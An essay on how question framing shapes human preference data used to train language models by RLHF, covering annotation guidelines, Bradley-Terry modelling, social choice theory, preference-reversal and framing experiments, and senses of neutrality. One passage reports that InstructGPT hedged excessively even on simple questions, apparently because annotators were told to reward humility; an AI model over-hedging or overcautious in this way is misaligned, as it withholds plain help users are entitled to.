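# Why Preference Elicitation Cannot Be Neutral, and What AI Designers Owe for How They Frame Questions

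## What it takes to elicit a preference

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people questions to find out what they want. Pollsters, economists and market researchers have done it for decades. AI developers now use it to build chatbots. They show people two or more answers from a language model, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. Research on constructed preferences, which people form while they answer, suggests that the question helps shape the answer rather than just measuring a preference that already existed. If that is right, whoever writes the questions has some say in how the finished model behaves.

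### One comparison and the decisions behind it

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot for help asking a manager for Friday off. Answer 1 is a two-sentence message, ready to send. Answer 2 offers three versions of the message, from casual to formal, with advice on whether to give a reason. An annotator (a person whose comparisons or ratings developers use to train or evaluate a model) reads both and is asked, "Which is better?"

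By that point other people have already made many decisions, but developers seldom publish the details. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that no open model has yet come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. But some projects have published enough for a comparison. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA released. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a smaller study, uses judgments from 87 participants.

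| Decision | Wang and colleagues | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which response is better, and by how much | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: which answer the participant would prefer to receive |
| Criteria | Helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity | Ouyang and colleagues: helpfulness first in training, truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation |
| Candidate answers | Two per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | Ouyang and colleagues: four to nine per prompt, from OpenAI's own models |
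| Scale | Six steps with no midpoint | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: five steps, with "about the same" in the middle |
| Way out | "Neither response is valid", for very bad pairs only | Ouyang and colleagues: a skip button, for very unclear tasks |
| Time and tools | Web search allowed, AI tools forbidden, written reasons required | Ouyang and colleagues: a total of the time spent, on the screen |
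| Pay | Rates by project, skill and local living costs at one vendor, at least the local minimum wage at the other | |
| People | Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions | Ouyang and colleagues: about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test |

Suppose the annotator finds the two Friday messages equally good. On the five-step scale she picks "about the same". NVIDIA's scale has no such option, and under its guidelines she should "slightly prefer the shorter one", so the same opinion is recorded as a mild preference for Answer 1. Neither scale would let her report having no opinion. Researchers do sometimes test such design choices. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares six response interfaces, including one that requires a full ranking with no indifference and another that accepts ties. Still, Lambert calls interface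 design more of an art than a science, because few people have studied how small changes affect users.

Some of these decisions, such as the order of the two answers, may matter little. The average score in NVIDIA's data is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so annotators as a group favoured neither position. The choice of vendor may matter more. For general, science and coding prompts, where Scale AI managed the annotators, scores peaked at a clear "better" on either side. For multilingual prompts, where Translated managed them, scores peaked near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or tacitly, to give stronger judgments, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. Because the vendor and the prompts changed together, their effects cannot be separated in these data.

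### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use such judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps.

1. Annotators judge outputs. They may compare two, or rank several. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.
2. Developers aggregate the judgments, where more than one annotator has judged the same outputs.
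3. They train a reward model, which predicts the annotators' judgments and can therefore give a score to any output, including ones that no annotator has seen.
4. They fine-tune the language model by reinforcement learning. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters towards higher scores.

The second step interacts with the first. NVIDIA collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose three annotators all consider the Friday messages tied. If each picks a side at random, then three times in four they will split two to one, the average will round to zero, and the pair will drop out of reward-model training. If all three instead follow the rule about length, they will all choose the shorter message, and the pair will stay in, recording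 their shared indifference as a consistent preference for brevity. Ouyang and colleagues mostly had a single contractor label each comparison, to save money, which leaves the reward model to average over the contractors' disagreements.

For the third step, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Give each answer a score r. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

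P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap of two about 88%. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

Two alternatives are widely used. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons, and people choose and word the principles that guide it.

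### What the formula assumes about annotators

As Lambert explains, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each item has a latent strength and that observed preferences are a noisy reflection of it. The standard version gives each answer one score for everyone, although annotators differ. The model treats the strength as existing before anybody asks, and its formula has no term for wording, order, scale or pay. It also implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well, but notes that people's measured preferences may not fit a single order and that the number and presentation of options may change the results.

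Inconsistency alone does not sink the model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged identical pairs again, without sight of their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. That sounds poor, but a person who picks A with probability 0.8 on each occasion, independently, will agree with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Bradley-Terry can describe her without difficulty, as someone with a score gap of about 1.4 and a good deal of noise. (The sample is tiny, and the sum ignores ties.)

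An instruction that consistently favours one type of answer biases the scores. One that made annotators equally kinder to all answers would do no harm, since only the differences between scores matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions had biased InstructGPT. It hedged too much, even on simple questions, and they thought this was partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility. Suppose that two answers are otherwise equal and the instruction leads 70 annotators in 100 to choose the more cautious one. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in favour of caution. Data collected under that single instruction cannot show whether the gap came from the annotators' taste or from the instruction.

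Annotators can agree closely even when the question has shaped their answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would have said to a different question. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, barely below the 72.4% the models reached on the labellers they were trained on. This is good evidence that the scores capture something the labellers shared. But all five groups had worked for the same project, where the same researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases.

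### Alignment as a social choice problem

Much of the recent criticism of RLHF concerns the second step, aggregation, and draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective preference or decision. The modern field began in the 1950s, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved an impossibility theorem. He looked for a rule that accepts any set of individual rankings, returns a complete and consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

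Giving up one of the conditions leaves many possible rules, and they can disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so a third method, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest of these results, A over B, and elects B.

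Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values, has the same structure when people disagree about what a model should do. A company releases one model, or a few, to millions of users. Conitzer and colleagues therefore ask which people should judge outputs, by what criteria, and how developers should combine the judgments. They argue that RLHF already combines them implicitly, and opaquely or badly, by fitting one reward function to everyone. They think a deliberately chosen rule would be fairer and more widely accepted. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, accept the parallel but warn that theorems about elections do not transfer directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the theory often assumes that each voter ranks all of them. Annotators see only a small sample of unlimited possible answers, and the resulting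 reward function has to score answers that no annotator judged.

Both approaches need a set of preferences to start from. In the example above, the 23 rankings are given before any rule is applied. Dai and Fleisig model each voter as having fixed preferences over features of a text. When they allow for cognitive bias, they add weights that distort the annotation but leave the voter's true utility unchanged. Conitzer and colleagues ask how expressed judgments relate to actual preferences, and they observe that different kinds of input may lead to differently aligned systems. Yet even their question assumes that actual preferences exist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one has to ask whether annotations are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

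### Frames and designers

The elicitation design is everything fixed before a person answers: wording, instructions, options, order, response format, defaults and context. A designer is any person, team or company with discretion over it. A frame is a feature of the elicitation design that can change the answer without changing the options, and a framing effect is a difference in answers caused by a difference in frame. In the Friday example, the two messages are the options, and the six-step scale and the rule about length are frames. Replacing Answer 2 with a worse draft would change the options rather than the frame, and asking a different annotator would change neither.

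The definition counts the criterion as a frame, because the options stay the same whether a team asks which answer is more helpful or which is more truthful. Someone could fairly object that these are two different questions, so we should expect different choices. That objection is strong for explicit criteria but much weaker for the order of the answers or the number of steps on a scale, which few people would regard as part of the question.

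Choice architecture, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the arrangement of a choice situation by someone who knows that the arrangement affects behaviour. That knowledge separates it from elicitation design in general. Developers of RLHF have had it from early on. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the instructions, who gave them and the setting of a paid job influenced the preferences they trained on. They added that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect the data and the model.

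This leaves two questions. Can any elicitation design be neutral, so that the designer's choices don't affect the answers? If not, what does that imply for designers who train widely used systems on those answers?

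## Evidence that questions help to form the answers

Whether an elicitation design can be neutral depends partly on whether people already have settled preferences. If they do, the designer only has to avoid disturbing them. Economic theory has traditionally assumed that people have such preferences and will rank the same options in the same order regardless of how the options are described or which method is used to ask. Around 1970 psychologists began to test these assumptions and found that both the description and the method can change the ranking.

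### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets. In one pair, one bet, the safe one, offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other, a long shot, offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

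The students first said which bet in each pair they would prefer to play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for that ticket. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite switch, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students rated their preferences as just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so the reversals can't be explained by students being close to indifferent.

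Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process the same information differently when they price bets than when they choose between them. Someone naming a price in dollars starts from the dollar amount she could win and adjusts it down for the odds, usually not far enough. On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the long shots were worth, and 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. A student in a later experiment explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

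Could this just be carelessness? Random error was enough to explain the changed answers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but it cannot account for these students. Let p be the probability that a student truly favours the safe bet, and suppose that students sometimes report the wrong bet, at one error rate when choosing and another when pricing. Whatever those two rates are,

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

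Here a is the share of cases in which the student chose the safe bet and also priced it higher (0.085), and b is the share in which the student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher (0.425). Similarly, c is the share in which the student chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher (0.031), and d is the share in which the student chose the long shot and also priced it higher (0.459). The right-hand side comes to about 0.29, but p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half, so no value of p fits. A Bradley-Terry model could describe the students' choices or the order of their prices, but not both with one set of scores.

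The first experiment involved no real money, but in a third, 14 men played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel, after long instructions and repeated chances to revise their answers. Six of them always reversed and five sometimes did. The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of the men out of reversing. They showed anyone who resisted how his answers could make him lose money forever. He would buy the long shot at his own high price, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, sell that bet at his own low price, and start again. Six men changed their answers after a little persuasion, and three only after this demonstration. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

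Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments and designed their own version to discredit the finding, but got reversals anyway. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that about nine in ten reversals came from the change of method, and only one in ten from people making circular choices. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%, as one would expect if naming a price in dollars draws attention to dollar amounts.

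The same thing happens without gambling. Slovic describes a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents picked the one that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. AI developers make a similar decision about question format when they ask annotators to compare answers or rate them separately, but road safety and chatbot answers are too different to assume that the same percentages would apply.

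### Same outcomes, different words

Both of those examples change the method of asking. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) changed only the description of the options. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

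| Wording | Certain option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die: 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving 600. But 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

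Each participant in this experiment answered only one version, so it does not show any individual changing her mind. But the share choosing the certain option fell by 50 percentage points, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have answered differently under the other wording. The rest could have given the same answer to both.

The two descriptions may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, and some readers may have understood it as "at least 200". For those readers, the wording described a different programme, so a different answer would be reasonable. This may explain part of the shift. It is also a problem for any study of framing, because someone has to decide when two wordings mean the same thing.

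### The thesis and three versions of it

Slovic thinks the research best fits the view that people construct their values as they answer. The alternatives are that people report existing values with some error, as they do their body temperature, or simply know them, as they know the multiplication table. In Slovic's view, people work out their preferences using whatever shortcuts the task suggests, rather than reading them off a "master list". For example, they may start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most prominent feature or ignore whatever the options share.

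Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, but not to everything. Where it does apply, the person asking the questions helps to form the answers. Slovic quotes an earlier paper in which he, Gregory and Lichtenstein wrote that designers of surveys that put a money value on the environment work as architects, not as archaeologists.

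People who write about constructed preferences often fail to distinguish three claims that need different evidence: that answers vary with the frame, that no stable preference lies behind the answers, and that the frame caused the preference.

The experiments above establish that answers vary with how the options are framed. Showing this only requires presenting the same options to similar people in two ways and comparing their answers.

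Preference reversals do not establish that stable preferences are missing. A man who has always preferred safe bets but is bad at pricing things would reverse exactly as Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted. The 1990 study offers some support for this explanation, because overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Slovic warns, though, that calling a price "too high" does not make the choice the true preference. One could equally treat the prices as correct and the choices as mistaken. Asking people for their reasons may not settle the matter either, because people sometimes defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

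A reversal caused by wording can also be stable. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in several groups, including university faculty and physicians. People who dislike both gambling with lives already saved and accepting certain deaths will give predictable answers to both wordings. Their attitudes are consistent, but they don't have a single ranking of the two programmes that holds under both descriptions, and a developer fitting a reward model needs such a ranking.

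To say that the frame caused the preference is a stronger claim, because a question might produce an answer without leaving the person with a new preference. Simon et al. (2008) found that the shifts in people's preferences while they made a decision were gone after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The researchers concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without binding themselves in later ones. Studying shifts that arise during a decision is not quite the same as comparing two wordings, but the result still makes it risky to infer a lasting preference from a framed answer. The distinction may not help much in training, because developers store the answer and train on it whether or not the annotator would still give it later.

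### From settled views to no view

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes a range of positions on how often people have stable preferences. At one end, people have a clear view on any question they might face, and the main danger is that a researcher will ask it badly. At the other end, people have clear views only on a few basic matters and must work out what those views imply for a new question. The researcher may then give them too little help, or so much that she steers them. In between, people have thought through some aspects of an issue and not others. Fischhoff expects settled views to be more common on topics that people know from experience, that have few consequences, and that they have had time and reason to think about.

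His range can be used to sort questions. An annotator who has often asked a boss for a day off probably knows what she wants from a message requesting Friday off. She is less likely to have a ready view on how far a chatbot should go in criticising a user's religion, though she surely has values that bear on it.

Some people have no view at all and answer anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse made this idea famous in 1964 with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of his findings, people's answers on several political issues had little correlation with their answers to the same questions later. Many seemed to be answering more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and attribute them to people's wish to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering a "don't know" option can change a survey's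 results dramatically, and neither of the scales in the Friday example had one. Low correlation doesn't prove that people have no attitude, since a vague question could have the same effect on people who do have one. But unlike a constructed preference, a non-attitude isn't based on considerations that matter to the person answering.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these effects in data from AI research. They used PRISM, in which people rate chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Most feedback datasets would have been useless for this because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

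Even these two datasets contain few exact repeats, so the researchers searched for near repeats. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picked out pairs with a similarity above 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where annotators never saw an identical prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation. 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

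Those percentages overstate the problem. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the chatbot had given different answers, which the annotator may have had good reason to score differently. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differed in a way that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked more broadly about pupils' personal details. Going by the classification in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases an annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful annotator should.

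The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the prompts in each to be the same request in different words. Of the 281 pairs of scores, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, two prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one mentioning "boron control systems" and the other "boron levels". One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0.

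Among annotators who saw both reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted the group as a whole. It did not do so in the other two pairs. In the pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. These changes would affect a reward model trained on many such annotators much less than one trained on a few.

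Caution is also warranted because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. One could argue that a request to "maximize reactor power output" sounds more like ordinary engineering than a request to ignore alarms. In addition, the wording varied in the prompts that annotators judged, not in the instructions or the scale, so these data provide little evidence about the parts of the design that a developer controls most directly.

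### Sorting the inconsistencies

To find out what lies behind an inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues propose a taxonomy of four kinds of response.

- A non-attitude: the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference: the annotator puts together a judgment from whatever seems relevant at the time.
- A measurement artefact: something went wrong with the task, as when an annotator misreads the response or the scale.
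- A genuine preference, which may still be only partly formed.

They applied it to 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated exactly the same response from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as artefacts (9%) and one as a partly formed genuine preference (2%).

The clearest supposed non-attitude involved a greeting. A user typed "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The annotator's deep values are unlikely to explain such different scores. An example of a constructed preference involved a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one annotator scored 87 and later 54. Either score is defensible, since the answer is balanced but also rather evasive.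 In one of the artefacts, a chatbot repeated the user's message back, and an annotator scored this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, presumably without reading it the second time.

The percentages from this exercise don't measure how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, which leaves out the possibly many people who rated a greeting the same way twice. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but a main reason for using that label was that they could not imagine a stable preference about such content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical from outside.

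The annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had some preference but no idea what the numbers meant. Scores need a standard of comparison, and a greeting does not provide one. The same person might have chosen "Hi there!" over an insult every time.

### The 18.6% result

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is their most quoted number, and it sounds alarming, so it matters how they decided who was inconsistent.

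They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, instead of using repeated items. Three language models helped with the grouping, and only labels on which all three agreed were kept. For each annotator, they then measured how much the scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation they would expect in a small random sample of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how the annotator scores, while a low ratio means the annotator treats prompts on the same theme alike.

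Annotators with ratios below the median scored prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, compared with 11 for panels from the less consistent half.

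So "removing inconsistent annotators" here means removing half of them, and keeping only the inconsistent half also flips a fair number of verdicts. Knowing how much consistency matters would require comparing both halves with a random half, and the paper gives no such figure. The bigger problem is how consistency is measured. Two prompts about privacy can differ a great deal in the harm they might do. An annotator who notices this will give scores that vary within the theme, and she will be rated less consistent than one who gives every privacy prompt an 80.

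The result shows that two defensible ways of choosing whose answers to count can lead to different verdicts on a noticeable share of prompts. This is a weaker finding than that one prompt in five got its label from people who had no real view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce better reward models, though they recommend checks with repeated items.

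Their data also contain contrary evidence. The ratios were clearly below 1 on average, so most annotators judged themes with more structure than chance would produce. The researchers found no small group of bad annotators who accounted for the inconsistency, since neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted much of it.

### Where the effects shrink

The same literature contains plenty of evidence that people cannot be led to just any answer.

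Tversky and Kahneman call their effects large and systematic, but "by no means universal". In one of their problems, respondents made two choices about money side by side, and 73% ended up with a combination worse than another available one. A different group of 86 people saw the combinations added up, which made it plain that one option offered more to win and less to lose with the same probabilities, and all of them chose it. When people can see that one option is better in every respect, they have little need to construct a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise expect stable preferences in many annotation tasks, particularly those where one response is clearly better, although they didn't test this separately.

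Preference reversals can also fade. When students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it, the predicted reversals became less common and the unpredicted ones more common. Slovic reports that two teams of economists, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994, eliminated reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Annotators seldom work under such conditions, and no market corrects them if they judge the same answer differently on different days.

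Framing effects proper have held up in replication. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect at roughly half its original strength. In *Political Preference Formation*, the political scientist James Druckman (2004) gave participants several classic framing problems, including the disease problem. The effects mostly disappeared when people also saw the opposite wording, or when they discussed the problem in a group whose members had started from different wordings. Annotators who work alone under one set of instructions don't get this exposure to other wordings, which is common in politics.

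The evidence therefore supports the view that the less settled a person's view is before a question, the more the question can shape the answer. It can have little influence when one response is plainly better or the annotator knows from experience what she wants. It can have much more when good considerations conflict and she has never had to weigh them, as with many questions about how a chatbot should handle politics, risk or offence. If she has no view, her answer may come entirely from the question's design and chance. How sharply this influence grows as views become less settled is uncertain, because no one has yet measured it by asking annotators repeated questions with controlled changes of framing. A single answer under one design also does not show how settled the annotator's view was.

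## What neutral could mean, and the argument that it is impossible

People use "neutral" to mean several things. A pollster who calls a survey neutral may mean that it doesn't influence respondents, that it treats both candidates alike, or only that nobody tried to rig it. An argument against one of these may not apply to the others. One argument is that if a question can shape the answer, no question is neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) comes close to this when it says that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral", because any design expands some actions and constrains others.

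### Five senses of neutral

In the Friday example, an annotator compares a short message addressed to a manager with a longer set of drafts. This comparison could be neutral in any of five senses.

1. **It exerts no influence.** Asking leaves what the annotator wants exactly as it was. A company might hope to achieve this by asking nobody anything and simply logging which drafts users send.
2. **It gives the same answer under every admissible frame.** The annotator picks the short message whichever one comes first, and whether the scale has five steps or six.
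3. **It accurately reports a preference that already exists.** She has always liked to keep messages to her boss short, and the record shows this.
4. **It treats the options symmetrically.** The software picks the order at random, and she can call either message "much better".
5. **Nobody chose its frame in order to favour an outcome.** The team uses a six-step scale because its software came with one, and has no interest in which message wins.

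An elicitation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a question leads an annotator to form a new view, and she would form the same one under every wording. Her answer doesn't depend on the frame, but she would have had no view if nobody had asked. Consistent answers can also be recorded inaccurately. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently under every layout, and the record would still be wrong about an annotator who understood the word differently from the developers.

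A question can treat its options symmetrically and still strongly influence the answer. Suppose an annotator reads until she finds a message that is good enough, then stops. If both messages are good enough, she picks whichever comes first. Randomizing the order gives each message an equal chance of being picked, but the order still determines her answer each time.

### Neutral effects and neutral reasons

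Political philosophers have long argued over a similar ambiguity. Many liberals hold that the state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their ideas of what makes a life worthwhile. This could mean neutrality of effect, which requires that the state's policies not make any conception more or less successful than its rivals. It could also mean neutrality of justification, which requires that the state not base its policies on a judgment that one conception is better.

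The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), objects to both neutrality of effects and neutrality of justification. The first is too strict, because hardly any policy has neutral effects. Even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish, since people are free to leave them. Neutrality of justification is too permissive. A government could give the majority's church a privileged position just to strengthen its own authority, without judging the church's teachings to be true. Its reasons would be neutral, but most people would not call the policy neutral.

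Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares how much the state helps or hinders each conception of the good, rather than how each one fares as a result. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The policy treats both sports alike, although softball benefits much more. By contrast, a tax of 25% on the goods used in one way of life and 15% on those used in another is unequal treatment, even if it has no effect on how many people follow either.

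Symmetry between options corresponds to neutral treatment, and not choosing a frame in order to favour an outcome is close to neutral justification. The demand for no influence resembles neutrality of effect and has the same problem, because effects have to be measured against a baseline and Patten's definition leaves open which baseline is "appropriate". For a question, the obvious baseline would be the answer a person gives when nobody has asked in any particular way, but there is no such answer. Accurate reporting has no real counterpart in this debate, because a town that opens a sports field isn't trying to measure anything.

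### The argument

Traditional theory describes a person's choice as c(A), where A is the set of available options. In *(A, f)*, the economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write it as c(A, f), where f is the frame. Suppose a voter picks one candidate from a ballot in alphabetical order (f) and another when the order is reversed (g). Then c(A, f) ≠ c(A, g), although the candidates in A are the same. The argument against neutrality can be stated in this notation.

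1. Every elicitation must fix some frame. A designer can observe c(A, f) for a particular f, but never c(A) by itself.
2. For many questions, admissible frames yield different answers: c(A, f) ≠ c(A, g) for some admissible f and g.
3. For some of these questions, no prior preference marks one frame as correct.
4. So for those questions, whatever frame the designer chooses partly determines the record, and she cannot defend it as the one that reveals what people already wanted.

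The first two premises are enough to show that the frame partly determines the record. The third rules out the defence that the designer can simply choose an accurate frame. A doctor's choice between a working thermometer and a broken one also affects the recorded temperature, but the doctor can use the working one because the patient has an actual temperature to measure. If people have no prior preference, the designer has nothing equivalent against which to check her question.

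Only the first premise of this argument is a point of logic. The other two are claims about people, and they could have been false. A person's c(A, f) could coherently be the same for every f, and traditional economic theory assumes that everyone's is. Arrow's theorem, by contrast, requires no facts about how voters behave, and it covers every rule that is supposed to handle all possible rankings. The argument here therefore cannot show that neutral elicitation is impossible in general. It applies only to questions on which frames make a difference, and someone has to find out which those are.

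### Must some frame be fixed?

Richard Thaler argued for the first premise in a debate with Glen Whitman that was partly about whether to put up a warning sign beside a river where people swim. In Cato Unbound's *The Argument Clinic* (2010), he wrote that "you must choose something, including not having a sign". Sticking to the facts doesn't determine what the sign should show, because a stated risk of 0.000017% and a picture of corpses can both be accurate.

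A comparison of two messages also needs an order, wording and a way to respond. Randomizing the order, offering a choice of scales or showing two wordings side by side would change f without removing it. The company that only logs which drafts users send can't avoid f either, since its app has to display the drafts somehow.

The premise is nearly trivial, though, which limits what it can prove. Asking people for their date of birth also fixes a frame, but that frame hardly ever matters. The designer also fixes only part of the frame. Grüne-Yanoff (2016), in *Framing*, a review of the research, notes that Tversky and Kahneman originally defined a decision frame as the decision-maker's own conception of the problem. That conception depends partly on the wording and partly on the decision-maker's norms, habits and personal characteristics. Two annotators who read the same instruction may therefore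 face different frames in this broader sense.

### Do admissible frames yield different answers?

Whether the premise is true depends on which frames count as admissible. If frames that use lies and threats count, the premise is true but uninteresting. If only frames that don't change the answer count, it is false by definition. The argument needs a standard of admissibility that avoids both results.

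People can have good reasons to respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions, meaning descriptions that are true in exactly the same circumstances. This is a problem for defining "neutral" as logical equivalence, which is the obvious candidate. In an experiment that Grüne-Yanoff describes, Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the other glass and then place the "half-empty" glass at the table's edge. Most people moved the glass that had been full. "Half-empty" evidently suggests that the glass used to contain more, so someone who cares about that can reasonably react differently to "half-full".

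In the disease problem, some readers may take the incomplete description of the certain option as a hint about what to choose. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the framing effect disappeared when researchers stated both how many people would survive and how many would die.

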